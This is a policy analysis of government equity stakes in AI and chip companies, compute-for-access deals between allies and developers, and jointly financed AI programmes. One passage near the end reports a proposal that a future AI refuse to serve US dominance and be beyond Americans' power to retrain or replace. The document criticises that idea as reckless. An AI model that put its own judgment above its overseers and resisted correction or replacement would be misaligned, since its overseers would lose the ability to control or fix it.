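A government that owns shares in a company keeps its shareholder rights until it sells, whereas its rights under a contract end when the contract expires. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counts 41 companies in which the US government has taken stakes since early 2025 (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Most of the companies are in chips, minerals and quantum computing. Politicians and AI executives have discussed extending the practice to frontier developers.

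### Profits and votes

A shareholding can bring its owner money, influence or both, depending on its terms.

| Holding | Claim on profits | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Dividends, and any gain when the owner sells | None |
| Voting shares | The same | Votes on directors, mergers and other matters that go to shareholders |
| Board seat | None by itself | A vote in the boardroom and a view of internal information |
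| Warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price | The gain if the share price rises above the fixed price | None until the holder buys the shares |
| Special share, often called a golden share | Usually none | A veto over named decisions |

Ordinary shareholder votes would give a government little influence over the AI decisions it cares about most. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but managers usually decide which models to train and when to release them. A government with 5% of the votes could not stop a release. A board seat would give it more influence, but the other directors could outvote its director, who would normally also owe a duty to the company. The government could block a release alone only if it held a veto over that specific decision.

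### Intel's grants become shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the American chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. About $5.7 billion came from grants for new factories and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Days earlier, President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump said he then suggested a 10% stake and that Tan agreed.

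The terms appear in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 22 August. The Commerce Department would let the payments go ahead only if it received the shares, so Intel would have put the $8.9 billion at risk by refusing. In return, Intel got the factory money sooner and with fewer conditions. A second *Form 8-K* (2025), on the closing of the deal five days later, lists what the government gave up, including the project milestones Intel had to meet before each payment and a share of the projects' cash flow above set thresholds. The government now had a stake in the whole company but could no longer hold back the factory money if Intel fell behind.

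The government's stake in Intel carries votes but hardly any influence. Intel described it as passive, with no board seat and no right to inside information. The government must vote for the board's candidates and proposals, which in effect protects the management. It may vote as it likes only on actions that would breach the agreement, seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, or make it harder for Intel to keep its promises. Intel warned investors that these voting terms would dilute the influence of other shareholders.

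The government also received a five-year warrant for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry, the business that manufactures chips. The warrant penalizes a sale of the foundry, because other shareholders would lose value when the government bought shares below the market price. At a share price of $30 the government would gain about $2.4 billion, but at $20 or less it would gain nothing. The penalty would therefore be small or absent when Intel would be most likely to sell the foundry, which is when the business is doing badly and the share price is low.

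Intel placed the shares for Secure Enclave with a third party, which releases them as the government pays. If some of the money is still unpaid when the programme ends, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the remaining shares free and the rest are cancelled. The government gains the share price minus $20 on each share it pays for, or the full price on half the shares if it doesn't pay, so below $40 a share it would make more money by not paying. It presumably wants the chips more than the profit, but a contract with an AI developer should not copy this clause.

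### MP Materials and the guaranteed price

The Defense Department's July 2025 deal with MP Materials, which runs the only large rare earth mine in the US, combined a government shareholding with guaranteed sales. MP Materials (2025) announced that the department would pay $400 million for preferred stock convertible into ordinary shares, and would also receive a warrant to buy more shares. The conversion price and the warrant's exercise price were both $30.03 a share. Together, the stock and warrant could give the department 15% of the company and make it the largest shareholder.

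The department also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium, two metals used in strong magnets. If the market price is lower, the department pays the difference. MP Materials received an average of $51 in 2024, and at that price the guarantee would cost $59 million for every thousand tonnes. For ten years after the company finishes a new magnet factory, the department will ensure that military or commercial customers buy everything the factory makes.

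Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, explain that the department also receives the first $30 million of yearly earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) above $140 million, and half of anything above $170 million. If earnings reached $200 million, the department would receive $45 million.

The company's share price rose from $30 to $63 in two weeks, which more than doubled the value of the department's shares. Part of this gain came from the government's own subsidy, because investors were paying for a company with a guaranteed minimum price for its products. Kannan and colleagues also note that a price floor for one company makes it harder for others to enter the business, though MP Materials already had few American rivals.

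The guarantees influenced MP Materials more than the government's shares did. The company could build the factory because it had a guaranteed customer and price, and banks committed $1 billion in loans on that basis. A frontier developer with plenty of customers would value such guarantees much less.

### The special share in US Steel

In June 2025 the US government obtained a say in US Steel through one special share. Nippon Steel of Japan wanted to take over the company for nearly $15 billion and needed approval on national security grounds. US Steel issued the share to the government as a condition of that approval. According to Just Auto, the share pays no dividend and required no investment.

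MarketBeat's *Trump gets 'golden share' power in US Steel buyout* reports that the holder of the golden share in US Steel can appoint a director and veto decisions affecting domestic steel production. Trump or someone he names holds these powers while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments will hold them under later presidents. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) delegated the veto powers to a Commerce official and appointed one of the department's lawyers as director, although MarketBeat had described the seat as one for an independent director.

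David Plotinsky, who used to lead foreign investment reviews at the Justice Department, told S&P Global that the government does not normally get shares in companies it reviews. It could insist when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel because Nippon would have lost the takeover by refusing. The government has no such leverage over a frontier developer unless a foreign company tries to buy the developer, or the developer needs some other approval badly enough to give up shares for it.

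A similar share in an AI company could require government consent for decisions such as moving model weights abroad, selling the company, or releasing a model that has failed an agreed security test. This would cover decisions that ordinary votes do not. But a veto over releases would amount to a licensing requirement without the published rules and rights of appeal that a licensing law could provide. It would also be dangerous to give one politician this veto. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, and a president with a veto could do the same by refusing consent without giving a reason.

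### Proposals for frontier developers

#### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Avcioglu (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households.

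The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving up 5% of its shares. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady) values those shares at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Under the plan, other leading developers would each contribute 5% of their shares to a fund resembling the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil income. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

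OpenAI would donate the shares, so the government would pay nothing, at least formally. It is less clear what OpenAI would get in return. The proposal became public days after officials had limited the release of GPT-5.6, and Avcioglu describes it as an attempt to ease political pressure. The idea was over a year old, so the restrictions cannot have prompted it, but they gave OpenAI a stronger reason to seek political support in Washington.

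#### Senator Sanders's levy

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half of each large AI company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies like Google would have to separate their AI business so that the tax applied only to that business. The president would appoint a seven-member board to run the sovereign wealth fund, and the Senate would confirm its members.

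Sanders wants the government to have control over AI companies as well as money from them. It would hold voting shares and have as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. With half the votes, it could block a decision but would need other owners' support to pass one.

McNeal (2026) reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that the fund is expected to be worth $7 trillion. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, which is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders admits that many of the companies make no profit.

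That admission understates the problem. A company normally pays the same dividend on every ordinary share, so to pay the fund 5% of the value of its half of the company, it would have to pay out 5% of the whole company's value. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be about $48 billion a year, or roughly 70% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic was making a small operating loss that quarter. Unless profits grow enormously, the fund would have to pay out much less or the companies would have to borrow.

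#### Warrants in return for public support

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes that the government receive small non-voting stakes or warrants from developers that benefit from public computing, defence contracts, electricity or access to chips. It argues that taxpayers who carry some of the risk should share in the gain. India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI on this basis, and the US already has similar deals outside frontier AI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2 billion to nine quantum computing companies in exchange for shares.

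#### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The government had announced no stake in OpenAI or any other frontier developer by December 2026. In November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) described the 5% stake only as something Altman had discussed. Congress had not enacted the Sanders bill, which had little chance under Republican control. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but Trump could veto a bill, and his remarks favour a partnership with the companies over a compulsory levy of half their shares. Nobody appears to have formally dropped either plan.

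Trump also said in November that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips. He had not proposed a size or terms.

### What the public would gain

The Intel stake is the best evidence that the public can profit. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value peaked at $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion, still $32 billion more than the government agreed to pay. But one very successful investment is weak evidence of how the next will perform, and the gain is unrealized until the government sells. It has been allowed to sell since August 2026, but only through broad public offerings.

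OpenAI's 5% would bring each American about $6 a year if a fund paid out 5% of the stake's $42.6 billion value annually. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, a larger claim on a profitable company than a 5% stake. But shares in a growing company can gain value years before it makes a taxable profit. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested paying for income support through taxes on AI companies or on capital gains, which would share the proceeds without making the government an owner.

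A stake would also outlast a contract. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements run for two years, while shares cover every model a developer makes. But a passive stake like the one in Intel doesn't guarantee access to those models or information about them. It also gives the government little to threaten with, because selling its shares quickly would lower the price it receives for them, whereas a customer can simply take its next order elsewhere. Once the developer has handed over the shares, it has no further reason to make concessions to keep the government as an owner.

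### A regulator that owns shares

Strict regulation becomes more unpopular as the public's share of AI profits grows. If a safety order delayed OpenAI's next model and cut the company's value by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, or $13 per American. This is small beside the damage a dangerous model could do, and a sensible official would ignore it. If every company in Sanders's $7 trillion fund lost 10% of its value, the fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 per person, and voters could see the loss in their yearly payments.

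The same conflict can arise when the government owns no shares. Since January 2026 the US has required part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, so it earns money by approving exports it is supposed to judge on security grounds. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out that owning part of Nvidia would complicate those decisions further. Trump also personally holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

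Owning shares in a supplier could also bias government purchasing. On a $200 million order with a 30% margin, a government that owns 5% of the supplier gets back $3 million of the profit, so a rival's bid only has to be more than 1.5% cheaper to be the better deal. If the government owned half the company, the rival's bid would have to be more than 15% cheaper. The bigger danger with a small stake is political, because officials who announced an investment want it to succeed. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a personal interest in one of the teams.

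The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warns that a government with shares would have a reason to rescue a failing developer. Altman said in late 2025 that the market should deal with OpenAI's mistakes. A stake probably adds less to the risk of a bailout than the developers' size does. Anthropic's collapse would hurt chipmakers, data centre owners and lenders whether or not the government held a 5% stake. The Sanders bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could still pay for one with other money.

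Kalash would hold the shares in a public fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and remove or cap their votes. Developers would get no protection from competition law or liability and no promise of a bailout. These rules would help, but in the US the president appoints the heads of most agencies and, under the Sanders bill, would also choose the fund's board. The government's existing stakes lack even that separation. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also decides on export controls, and nobody manages the government's whole portfolio.

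### One developer or all of them

A stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favour it over Anthropic and Google. Equal stakes in every leading developer would remove most of that bias, and the public would benefit no matter which company came out ahead. The government would also have less to gain from a race between the developers, since a customer who moved from one to another would add little to its total profit. It might therefore be more willing to slow all of them down for safety, but it might equally accept high prices and weak competition.

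Under the Sanders bill, a newcomer with less than $200 million in sales would remain outside government ownership and compete against rivals half-owned by the government that regulates it. A government with stakes in all the leading developers would also have a reason to regulate the whole industry leniently, even if it no longer favoured one developer over another.

Equal stakes are also hard to arrange by consent. If OpenAI gives shares and Anthropic refuses, the government would hold a stake in only one of them, which the plan was meant to avoid. It could press Anthropic with export controls, but shares given under that pressure would hardly be voluntary. A law covering every developer above a certain size would be fairer than a series of private deals, and clearer for courts to review. DeHaven notes that the administration has built its current portfolio without approval from Congress.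 Intel warned its investors that a court or Congress might later find its deal unauthorised.

### Shares at once or warrants in stages

Suppose a developer worth $800 billion wants $1 billion of public electricity and computing. If the government provides it all now for shares of equal value, it owns 0.125% of the company and keeps that stake whatever the developer does next. Alternatively, it could provide $250 million worth at a time, each after an agreed security test, and receive warrants with each instalment. If the developer failed the second test, the government could stop after providing a quarter of the total.

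A government that mainly wants a return should take shares early. This protects its money better because it can sell the shares even if the project fails, while warrants may end up worthless. A government that wants to change what a developer does should keep the payments in stages, which gives it more influence because the developer still has something to lose. The US government gave up this advantage in the Intel deal when it removed the milestones.

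A penalty warrant like the one on Intel's foundry could put far more pressure on a developer than a contract of ordinary size. Suppose the same developer promises to run agreed tests before releasing a model, and grants the government a warrant for 1% of its shares at today's price that can be used only if it breaks that promise. If the company's value rises by half and it breaks the promise, the government gains about $4 billion at the other shareholders' expense, more than a hundred times the limit for the Pentagon order. An independent arbiter would have to decide whether the developer had broken its promise, since the government would profit from finding that it had.

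The developer would agree to such a warrant only in return for something valuable, such as a grid connection or a promise of faster reviews. An allied government can seldom offer an American developer either. It can buy shares, as any investor can now that Anthropic is listed, and Gulf states already invest heavily in AI. But 1% of Anthropic would cost around $10 billion and would not entitle the buyer to use its models.

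## Guaranteed access for allied governments in return for data centres and supplies

An allied government that relies on a frontier model depends on both the developer that sells it and the US government, which can forbid its export. A contract with the developer does not bind the US government. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance the developer cuts a country off, and an independent 5% chance the US government orders it to. The country then has about a 90% chance of keeping its access for the year, and a contract that eliminated the first risk would raise this only to 95%.

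An AI developer may refuse to serve a country even if it has nothing against it. In *Cut Off*, a post from May 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects the best models to become scarce. Leicht explains that developers will withhold dangerous capabilities and restrict customers who might copy a model by training another on its answers. Developers also lack the chips to serve everyone, and the US government may use its control over releases to win unrelated disputes. A software company can add a new country at almost no cost, but an AI developer has to take chips away from other customers. An ally therefore can't count on getting access just because it is willing to pay. Leicht wants allies to offer to host the data centres that hold the chips in return for access, a deal known as compute-for-access.

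### How a compute-for-access deal works

Leicht described the deal in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. The country finds a site, grants the permits quickly, connects it to the grid and perhaps provides cheap electricity. Ideally, the developer or a large cloud company pays for the building and chips. The developer gains capacity to run its models and, in return, promises in writing that the country will get the same models as the US commercial market.

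A country that offers data centres in return for access has to build them quickly. Leicht thinks a developer would probably accept an offer of about one gigawatt, built in one to two years. His benchmark for building a large data centre is 18 to 24 months. Developers also have political reasons to build abroad, such as local opposition to data centres in the US and the risk of having all their capacity under one government, but they will not wait four years for a data centre.

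Few countries can meet that schedule. *Easing data centre integration in Europe* (Kuneman, 2026) reports that waits for a grid connection can reach seven to ten years. Permits in the EU often take more than 48 months, according to the European think tank CFG. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests special zones with faster construction. The Future Society warns that Europe may also have to offer subsidies, tax breaks or looser environmental rules, which could cancel out the gains. An old industrial site with spare power is a better offer than a larger project that has no grid connection.

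Parity with the US market does not cover models that a developer gives only to selected companies, as Anthropic first did with Mythos, or versions made for the US government. Leicht thinks allies can get these models only by meeting shared security standards, which would include checks for ties to China, and that data centres would help less.

### Terms that decide whether the promise holds

Developers will release several new models before a data centre ordered today opens, so the contract needs to guarantee access to later models, as an agency would also want, with a deadline such as seven days after each model's US release. It should also guarantee the same prices and usage limits as in the US. Otherwise a developer could offer the newest model but let the country's customers use very little of it.

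A developer can use a data centre in Norway to serve customers in Germany, so hosting the chips does not give a country's own hospitals priority. A host country could reserve a tenth of a one-gigawatt site for its essential services to use in a shortage, on the same terms as other reserved capacity.

#### Cutting the power

If the developer breaks its promise, the country can stop supplying electricity. Leicht points out that this would leave investors with an expensive data centre they could not use. The first gigawatt of data centre capacity planned in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is expected to cost $30 billion. If its owners spread that over five years, each idle day would cost them about $16 million, so in less than two weeks they would lose more than the maximum value of a Pentagon agreement.

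The threat to cut power works only if the developer or its partners own the site. If a local company paid for it, the cut would mainly hurt that company. It would also end jobs and frighten off other foreign companies, so a government might hesitate. A contract could start with a milder penalty, such as ending the electricity discount, and allow a power cut only after several months without access.

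The country may want to take over the chips and run another model on them. It would need a rival developer's permission or an open-weight model, and American export licences may restrict who can use the chips. It should settle these issues before construction starts, when it can still choose another partner.

#### When Washington orders the cut

A developer will want an exception for US government orders, since it cannot lawfully supply a banned model. If it gets a complete exception, the deal protects the country only from the developer's own decisions. Leicht wants the developer to bear some of this risk because it would then lobby Washington to exempt the host country. Nvidia and other companies that have invested in the project might lobby too.

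That protection would be expensive. If there were a 10% chance over ten years that an export order would make a $30 billion site useless early in its life, the expected loss would be $3 billion. A discount of $20 per megawatt-hour on a gigawatt of constant use would save the developer only about $1.75 billion over the same period. The country would have to make up the difference, most plausibly by getting the site running sooner than anyone else could. Leicht accepts that the incentive must match the risk, and is optimistic because developers are short of capacity.

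A compromise would excuse the developer from supplying the banned model but require it to apply for a licence at once and, if the order allows, keep the previous model running. The developer would also lose its electricity discount until access returned. It would still have a reason to lobby, without risking the whole site.

Leicht prefers contracts with developers to agreements with the US government, because government agreements can bring in unrelated disputes. Chatham House, a British foreign policy think tank, recommends agreements between governments that set out access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them. An ally needs both kinds of agreement, because the developer and the US government each control part of its access. The ally might ask Washington for a narrow commitment, such as a licence exception for named secure facilities and 60 days' notice before ending the exception.

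### The export order of June 2026

Leicht called the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a "red herring" in the debate over compute-for-access deals. He said Fable was unavailable in every market, so the shutdown would not have broken a promise of equal treatment. He was speaking in an interview that Reed (2026) dates to 19 June, when the models were still off.

He is right about how such a clause would have applied, but the clause is weak because a British company could have lost its best model for almost 20 days without having any claim against Anthropic. Equal treatment does little to protect a hospital or power company, which also needs a guaranteed minimum service.

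Leicht also argued that Washington would rarely restrict a model abroad while allowing it at home, since a danger serious enough to justify the restriction would justify keeping the model from Americans too. But the June order restricted only foreigners, and Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not check nationality in time.

Concerns about an ally's own companies may also lead to a restriction. Reed, who conducted the interview, cited a Wired report that the order was partly a response to Anthropic giving SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials alleged had ties to China, access to Mythos. A country seeking guaranteed access might therefore have to let Washington vet its companies.

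The order does not show whether lobbying by developers would protect a host country, because no guaranteed-access deal was in place. The US government lifted the controls after Anthropic made promises to it, and soon took a larger role in distribution. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

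Britain's official testers, who had lacked access to Mythos 5.1, also depend on the US government's goodwill. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said they were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He said conversations with the US made him confident that this would continue, but that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

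### What the existing agreements promise

In the June interview, Leicht said guaranteed access was not yet part of any deal framework. The main agreements and policies since 2025 support his claim.

| Agreement or policy | What the country offers | What it receives | Status of model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, 2025 | Site, energy, investment in American data centres, an end to AI ties with China | Advanced chips and American partners | Expected, but with no known guarantee of parity |
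| UK–OpenAI memorandum, 2025 | Cooperation with government | Possible investment and use of AI in public services | Intention only |
| US–UK technology memorandum | Cooperation on research, exports and infrastructure | The same from the US | Intention only |
| UK Data Centre Covenant, 2026 | Faster grid connections and ministerial support | Computing for critical services | A government aim, not a developer's promise |

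#### The Gulf

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, under a framework between the two governments. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium that is to build it with American partners. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after the data centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

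The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Chatham House believes Abu Dhabi negotiated from a strong position and gained access to advanced models. Leicht thinks the UAE could not ask for much more than the chips, whose export was already controversial in Washington. The two views are compatible if the UAE can use the models but has no guarantee of continued access.

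The first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026, about 19 months after the announcement. So even a rich country with plenty of energy planned to deliver only a fifth of Leicht's gigawatt within his benchmark time. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

War has since made the site less attractive. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread the project over several sites and may put some of it underground, though G42 says work is progressing as planned. Developers that build abroad to depend less on Washington may have to accept greater physical danger.

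Abu Dhabi is also becoming a larger OpenAI customer and possibly a larger investor. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a partnership in which the state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's systems to plan production. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says regional funds were reportedly discussing a role in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. These ties give OpenAI more to lose by refusing the UAE, but they do not limit what the US government can order.

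UA.News reports that Saudi Arabia has also attracted OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google to its projects. No publicly known Saudi agreement appears to guarantee access to a frontier model, and a company can join a project without promising to supply its best model or any successor.

#### Britain and Norway

The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) records the "shared intent" of OpenAI and DSIT, Britain's science and technology department. DSIT's accompanying announcement, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, describes the memorandum as voluntary and not legally binding, so Britain could not use it to demand access to a model.

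The US–UK text is no firmer. In The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, part of the Technology Prosperity Deal, the two governments speak of promoting AI exports and "exploring opportunities" to build secure infrastructure together. Within about a year, Britain had met refusals from both the US government and a US company. Leicht recounts that the US brought food safety standards into talks on the deal in December 2025, and that OpenAI later backed away from its British Stargate project, citing copyright and energy prices.

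Stargate Norway was similarly disappointing. Leicht thinks it contained the beginnings of an exchange, but OpenAI withdrew from part of the project. Modern Power Systems' *Aker Nscale JV signs infrastructure agreement with MS* reports that Microsoft has agreed to use the site at Narvik, so the capacity still has a customer. But a promise from OpenAI would have been worth little to Norway once OpenAI no longer needed the site.

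In October 2026 Britain published a more concrete offer. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that the country needs six gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, partly to have "secure access to AI models locally". That is about three times the capacity of all British data centres today, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). At the price of Stargate UAE, six gigawatts would cost around $180 billion, and most of the money would have to come from private investors.

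"Strategic" data centres that pass five tests may get faster grid connections, including through capacity that other projects have given up. One test, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026), is secure British access to computing for critical services. ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* says operators should also take part in exercises on which services to prioritise in a disruption, and describes much of the policy as aspirational. As of November, the government had not defined "strategic".

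The Covenant comes close to a compute-for-access deal but leaves out the model developer. A data centre owner can promise Britain computing power, but usually cannot promise permission to run Claude or GPT on it. Britain could close this gap by reserving the fastest grid connections for sites whose main customer has signed an access agreement, but it would first need enough power to offer. Microsoft recently withdrew from a planned £2 billion data centre in Essex, reportedly after a warning that enough electricity might not be available until the early to mid-2030s.

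### Chip equipment, factories, money and joint purchasing

| What allies can offer | Why a developer or the US wants it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and memory | American chip supply depends on it | Withholding it invites retaliation and works slowly |
| Advanced manufacturing and industrial data | AI designs still need testing and production | Takes years to build into a developer's business |
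| Investment | Pays for data centres and research | Other investors can supply the same money |
| Joint public purchasing | A large and predictable customer | Members may make separate deals |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea is a leading producer of the memory those chips use. Leicht thinks allies could use these supplies to bargain and threaten, though he mainly has in mind a joint project that would need American chips. Forethought, a research organisation, goes further and suggests that allies be willing to sell chips and equipment to China if the US denies those allies frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rejects using the supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid.

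Brookings has the better case for most disputes. American rules already reach some foreign equipment made with US technology. Withholding new machines would also take months or years to affect chip output, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the June order. The threat is more useful in negotiations over a general agreement, where both sides have time to consider the damage.

Factories offer allied governments a less hostile route to access. Leicht notes that a model may design a medicine, but someone still has to test and manufacture it. Companies with production lines, technical data and expert staff can make themselves hard to replace. Chatham House recommends formal partnerships that exchange these strengths for guaranteed long-term access. But the companies own these assets, and a carmaker may sell its data to a developer for a discount that doesn't benefit its country's hospitals.

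An investor also has to negotiate access before it hands over the money. A fund can do this when it takes part in a new financing round, as Gulf funds may do with OpenAI. Forethought proposes investing billions in developers after they list their shares, in return for access. But buying shares on the stock market pays their previous owners and gives the developer no reason to promise anything.

#### Buying together

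Allies could carry more weight as customers by pooling their purchases. A government that spends $400 million a year would account for about 0.5% of Anthropic's October 2026 run rate, and ten buying together would account for about 5%. With the margin and probabilities used for the Pentagon order, Anthropic would accept conditions costing up to about $600 million to win their joint business.

The members would have to commit to buying together before negotiating. If each can still sign alone, the developer can offer one a discount and leave the others with a smaller order. Members would also have to keep their conditions few, since meeting the demands of ten governments could easily cost the developer more than $600 million. COVAX showed that a joint buyer can still be served after customers with direct contracts.

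Chatham House wants partner countries to align their procurement standards and bargain together with AI suppliers. Brookings instead wants "binding and reciprocal procurement" so that suppliers in the allied countries have enough guaranteed customers to attract finance. The Brookings approach seems more promising, because American developers short of chips may gain little from another large customer, while a young European or Japanese company could gain its first reliable income.

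In a similar arrangement between private companies, five large European firms have committed to buy computing capacity that the French developer Mistral has not yet built, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. Mistral has not published how much capacity is involved, the price or the delivery dates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the commitment is.

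### Importing AI or keeping some independent capacity

In *Import Imperatives*, a February 2026 post, Leicht argues that most countries should import frontier AI instead of trying to build it. He wants governments to sign framework agreements with developers that cover models for public use and basic guarantees for companies. He divides importers' risks into three kinds and proposes a different remedy for each.

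| Risk | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|
| The developer raises prices or offers a weaker model | Systems that work with several developers' models |
| The developer or cloud company limits supply | Contracts with providers in different places, plus some domestic capacity |
| The exporter ends access completely | Secure national facilities for essential uses and a less capable allied model as a fallback |

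This helps a government avoid paying for the wrong protection. A government does not need its own model to deal with a price rise, and a second American supplier will not help if the US government bans both from exporting.

Leicht's main objection to national developers is that they can fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into one may keep waiting for it to succeed while better import deals disappear. It may then force its hospitals and companies to use the weaker product to justify the investment. He would support such developers only if they did not distract from imports, and suggests that Mistral might survive as a shared European fallback.

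To reduce the political danger of dependence, Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries keep enough capacity in important parts of the AI supply chain to resist coercion through any single cut-off. They would share large training runs, computing and testing, while each country controlled its own applications. They would concentrate on robots and industrial systems for places like railways, hospitals and power grids, where buyers may pay more for a supplier they trust. Chatham House similarly recommends that countries with a mix of suppliers keep money in reserve and agree on replacements before they need them.

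Brookings estimates that its programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Brookings's most promising example, Japan's Noetra project, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so would still depend on American exports. The US may also object. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter saying that members of Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain group, could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It is not known whether the department sent the letter.

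The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Leicht also wants a fallback and Brookings also wants to keep buying American AI. They disagree about how likely a long cut-off is and how useful an older model would be during it. Suppose frontier models are worth $10 billion a year to a country, a fallback would preserve $6 billion of that, and there is a 5% chance each year of losing access for the whole year. The fallback is worth $300 million a year. If the cut-off would last only 20 days, the fallback is worth about $16 million a year.

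Those figures support building a small shared fallback rather than a costly national champion, though they leave out the bargaining value of having an alternative to American models. A country that can manage for a year without those models has less reason to accept a bad offer. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models already provide a cheap fallback for many uses, so public money should go first to services that cannot safely use them.

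The June order strengthens the case for some independent capacity, because no contract with Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for foreign users, but it doesn't make a national frontier model affordable. Leicht said in the interview that restrictions were arriving sooner than he had expected and he had hoped for at least another year to set up access deals. If Washington blocked such deals or stopped chips from reaching allied data centres, he would turn to a joint allied frontier project.

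### Influence over development

Hosting a data centre that runs finished models gives a country almost no say in how those models are trained, because the developer has already chosen the training data, the safeguards and the requests the model refuses. Britain joined the F-35 programme early enough to influence the design, but a country that trades computing capacity for access receives whatever American customers receive. Access to restricted models would also require meeting American security standards, so the country may have to change its own practices.

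Forethought proposes that allies use their leverage, while they still have it, to demand not only guaranteed access but also that the most powerful future AI refuse to help the US dominate other countries. It admits that this could be nearly impossible to verify, because the refusal would last only if Americans could not retrain or replace the system. The US would also be giving lasting political and military power to an AI system, which many people would reasonably consider reckless.

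The proposal's smaller demands are more realistic. Allies could ask to see the documents that define how models used by the US government should behave, and press for military AI that obeys international law. They could also offer fast grid connections only to developers that give their testing institutes early access to models. A developer that needs a gigawatt of power by next year might agree to share its behaviour rules and test results, though after the White House's request in September it might need American permission to share the model itself.

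## Proposals for jointly financed AI programmes

Allies that trade data centre capacity for access get a model that someone else has already designed. Several researchers have instead proposed programmes in which governments would help pay for frontier AI from the start and share decisions about how to train, release and use it. Nobody has set up such a programme. Three of the five proposals below would include the United States.

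### A US-led partnership that starts with a pilot

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the US, its allies and private companies train frontier models together. Members might include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. Governments would share the cost with technology companies and large investors, and would decide after each stage whether to pay for the next.

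| Phase | What the partners do |
|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Settle the structure, funding, site and private partners, and commit to buying the next generation of chips |
| 2. Pilot | Build a computing cluster, train a frontier model with safety tests throughout, and give members access |
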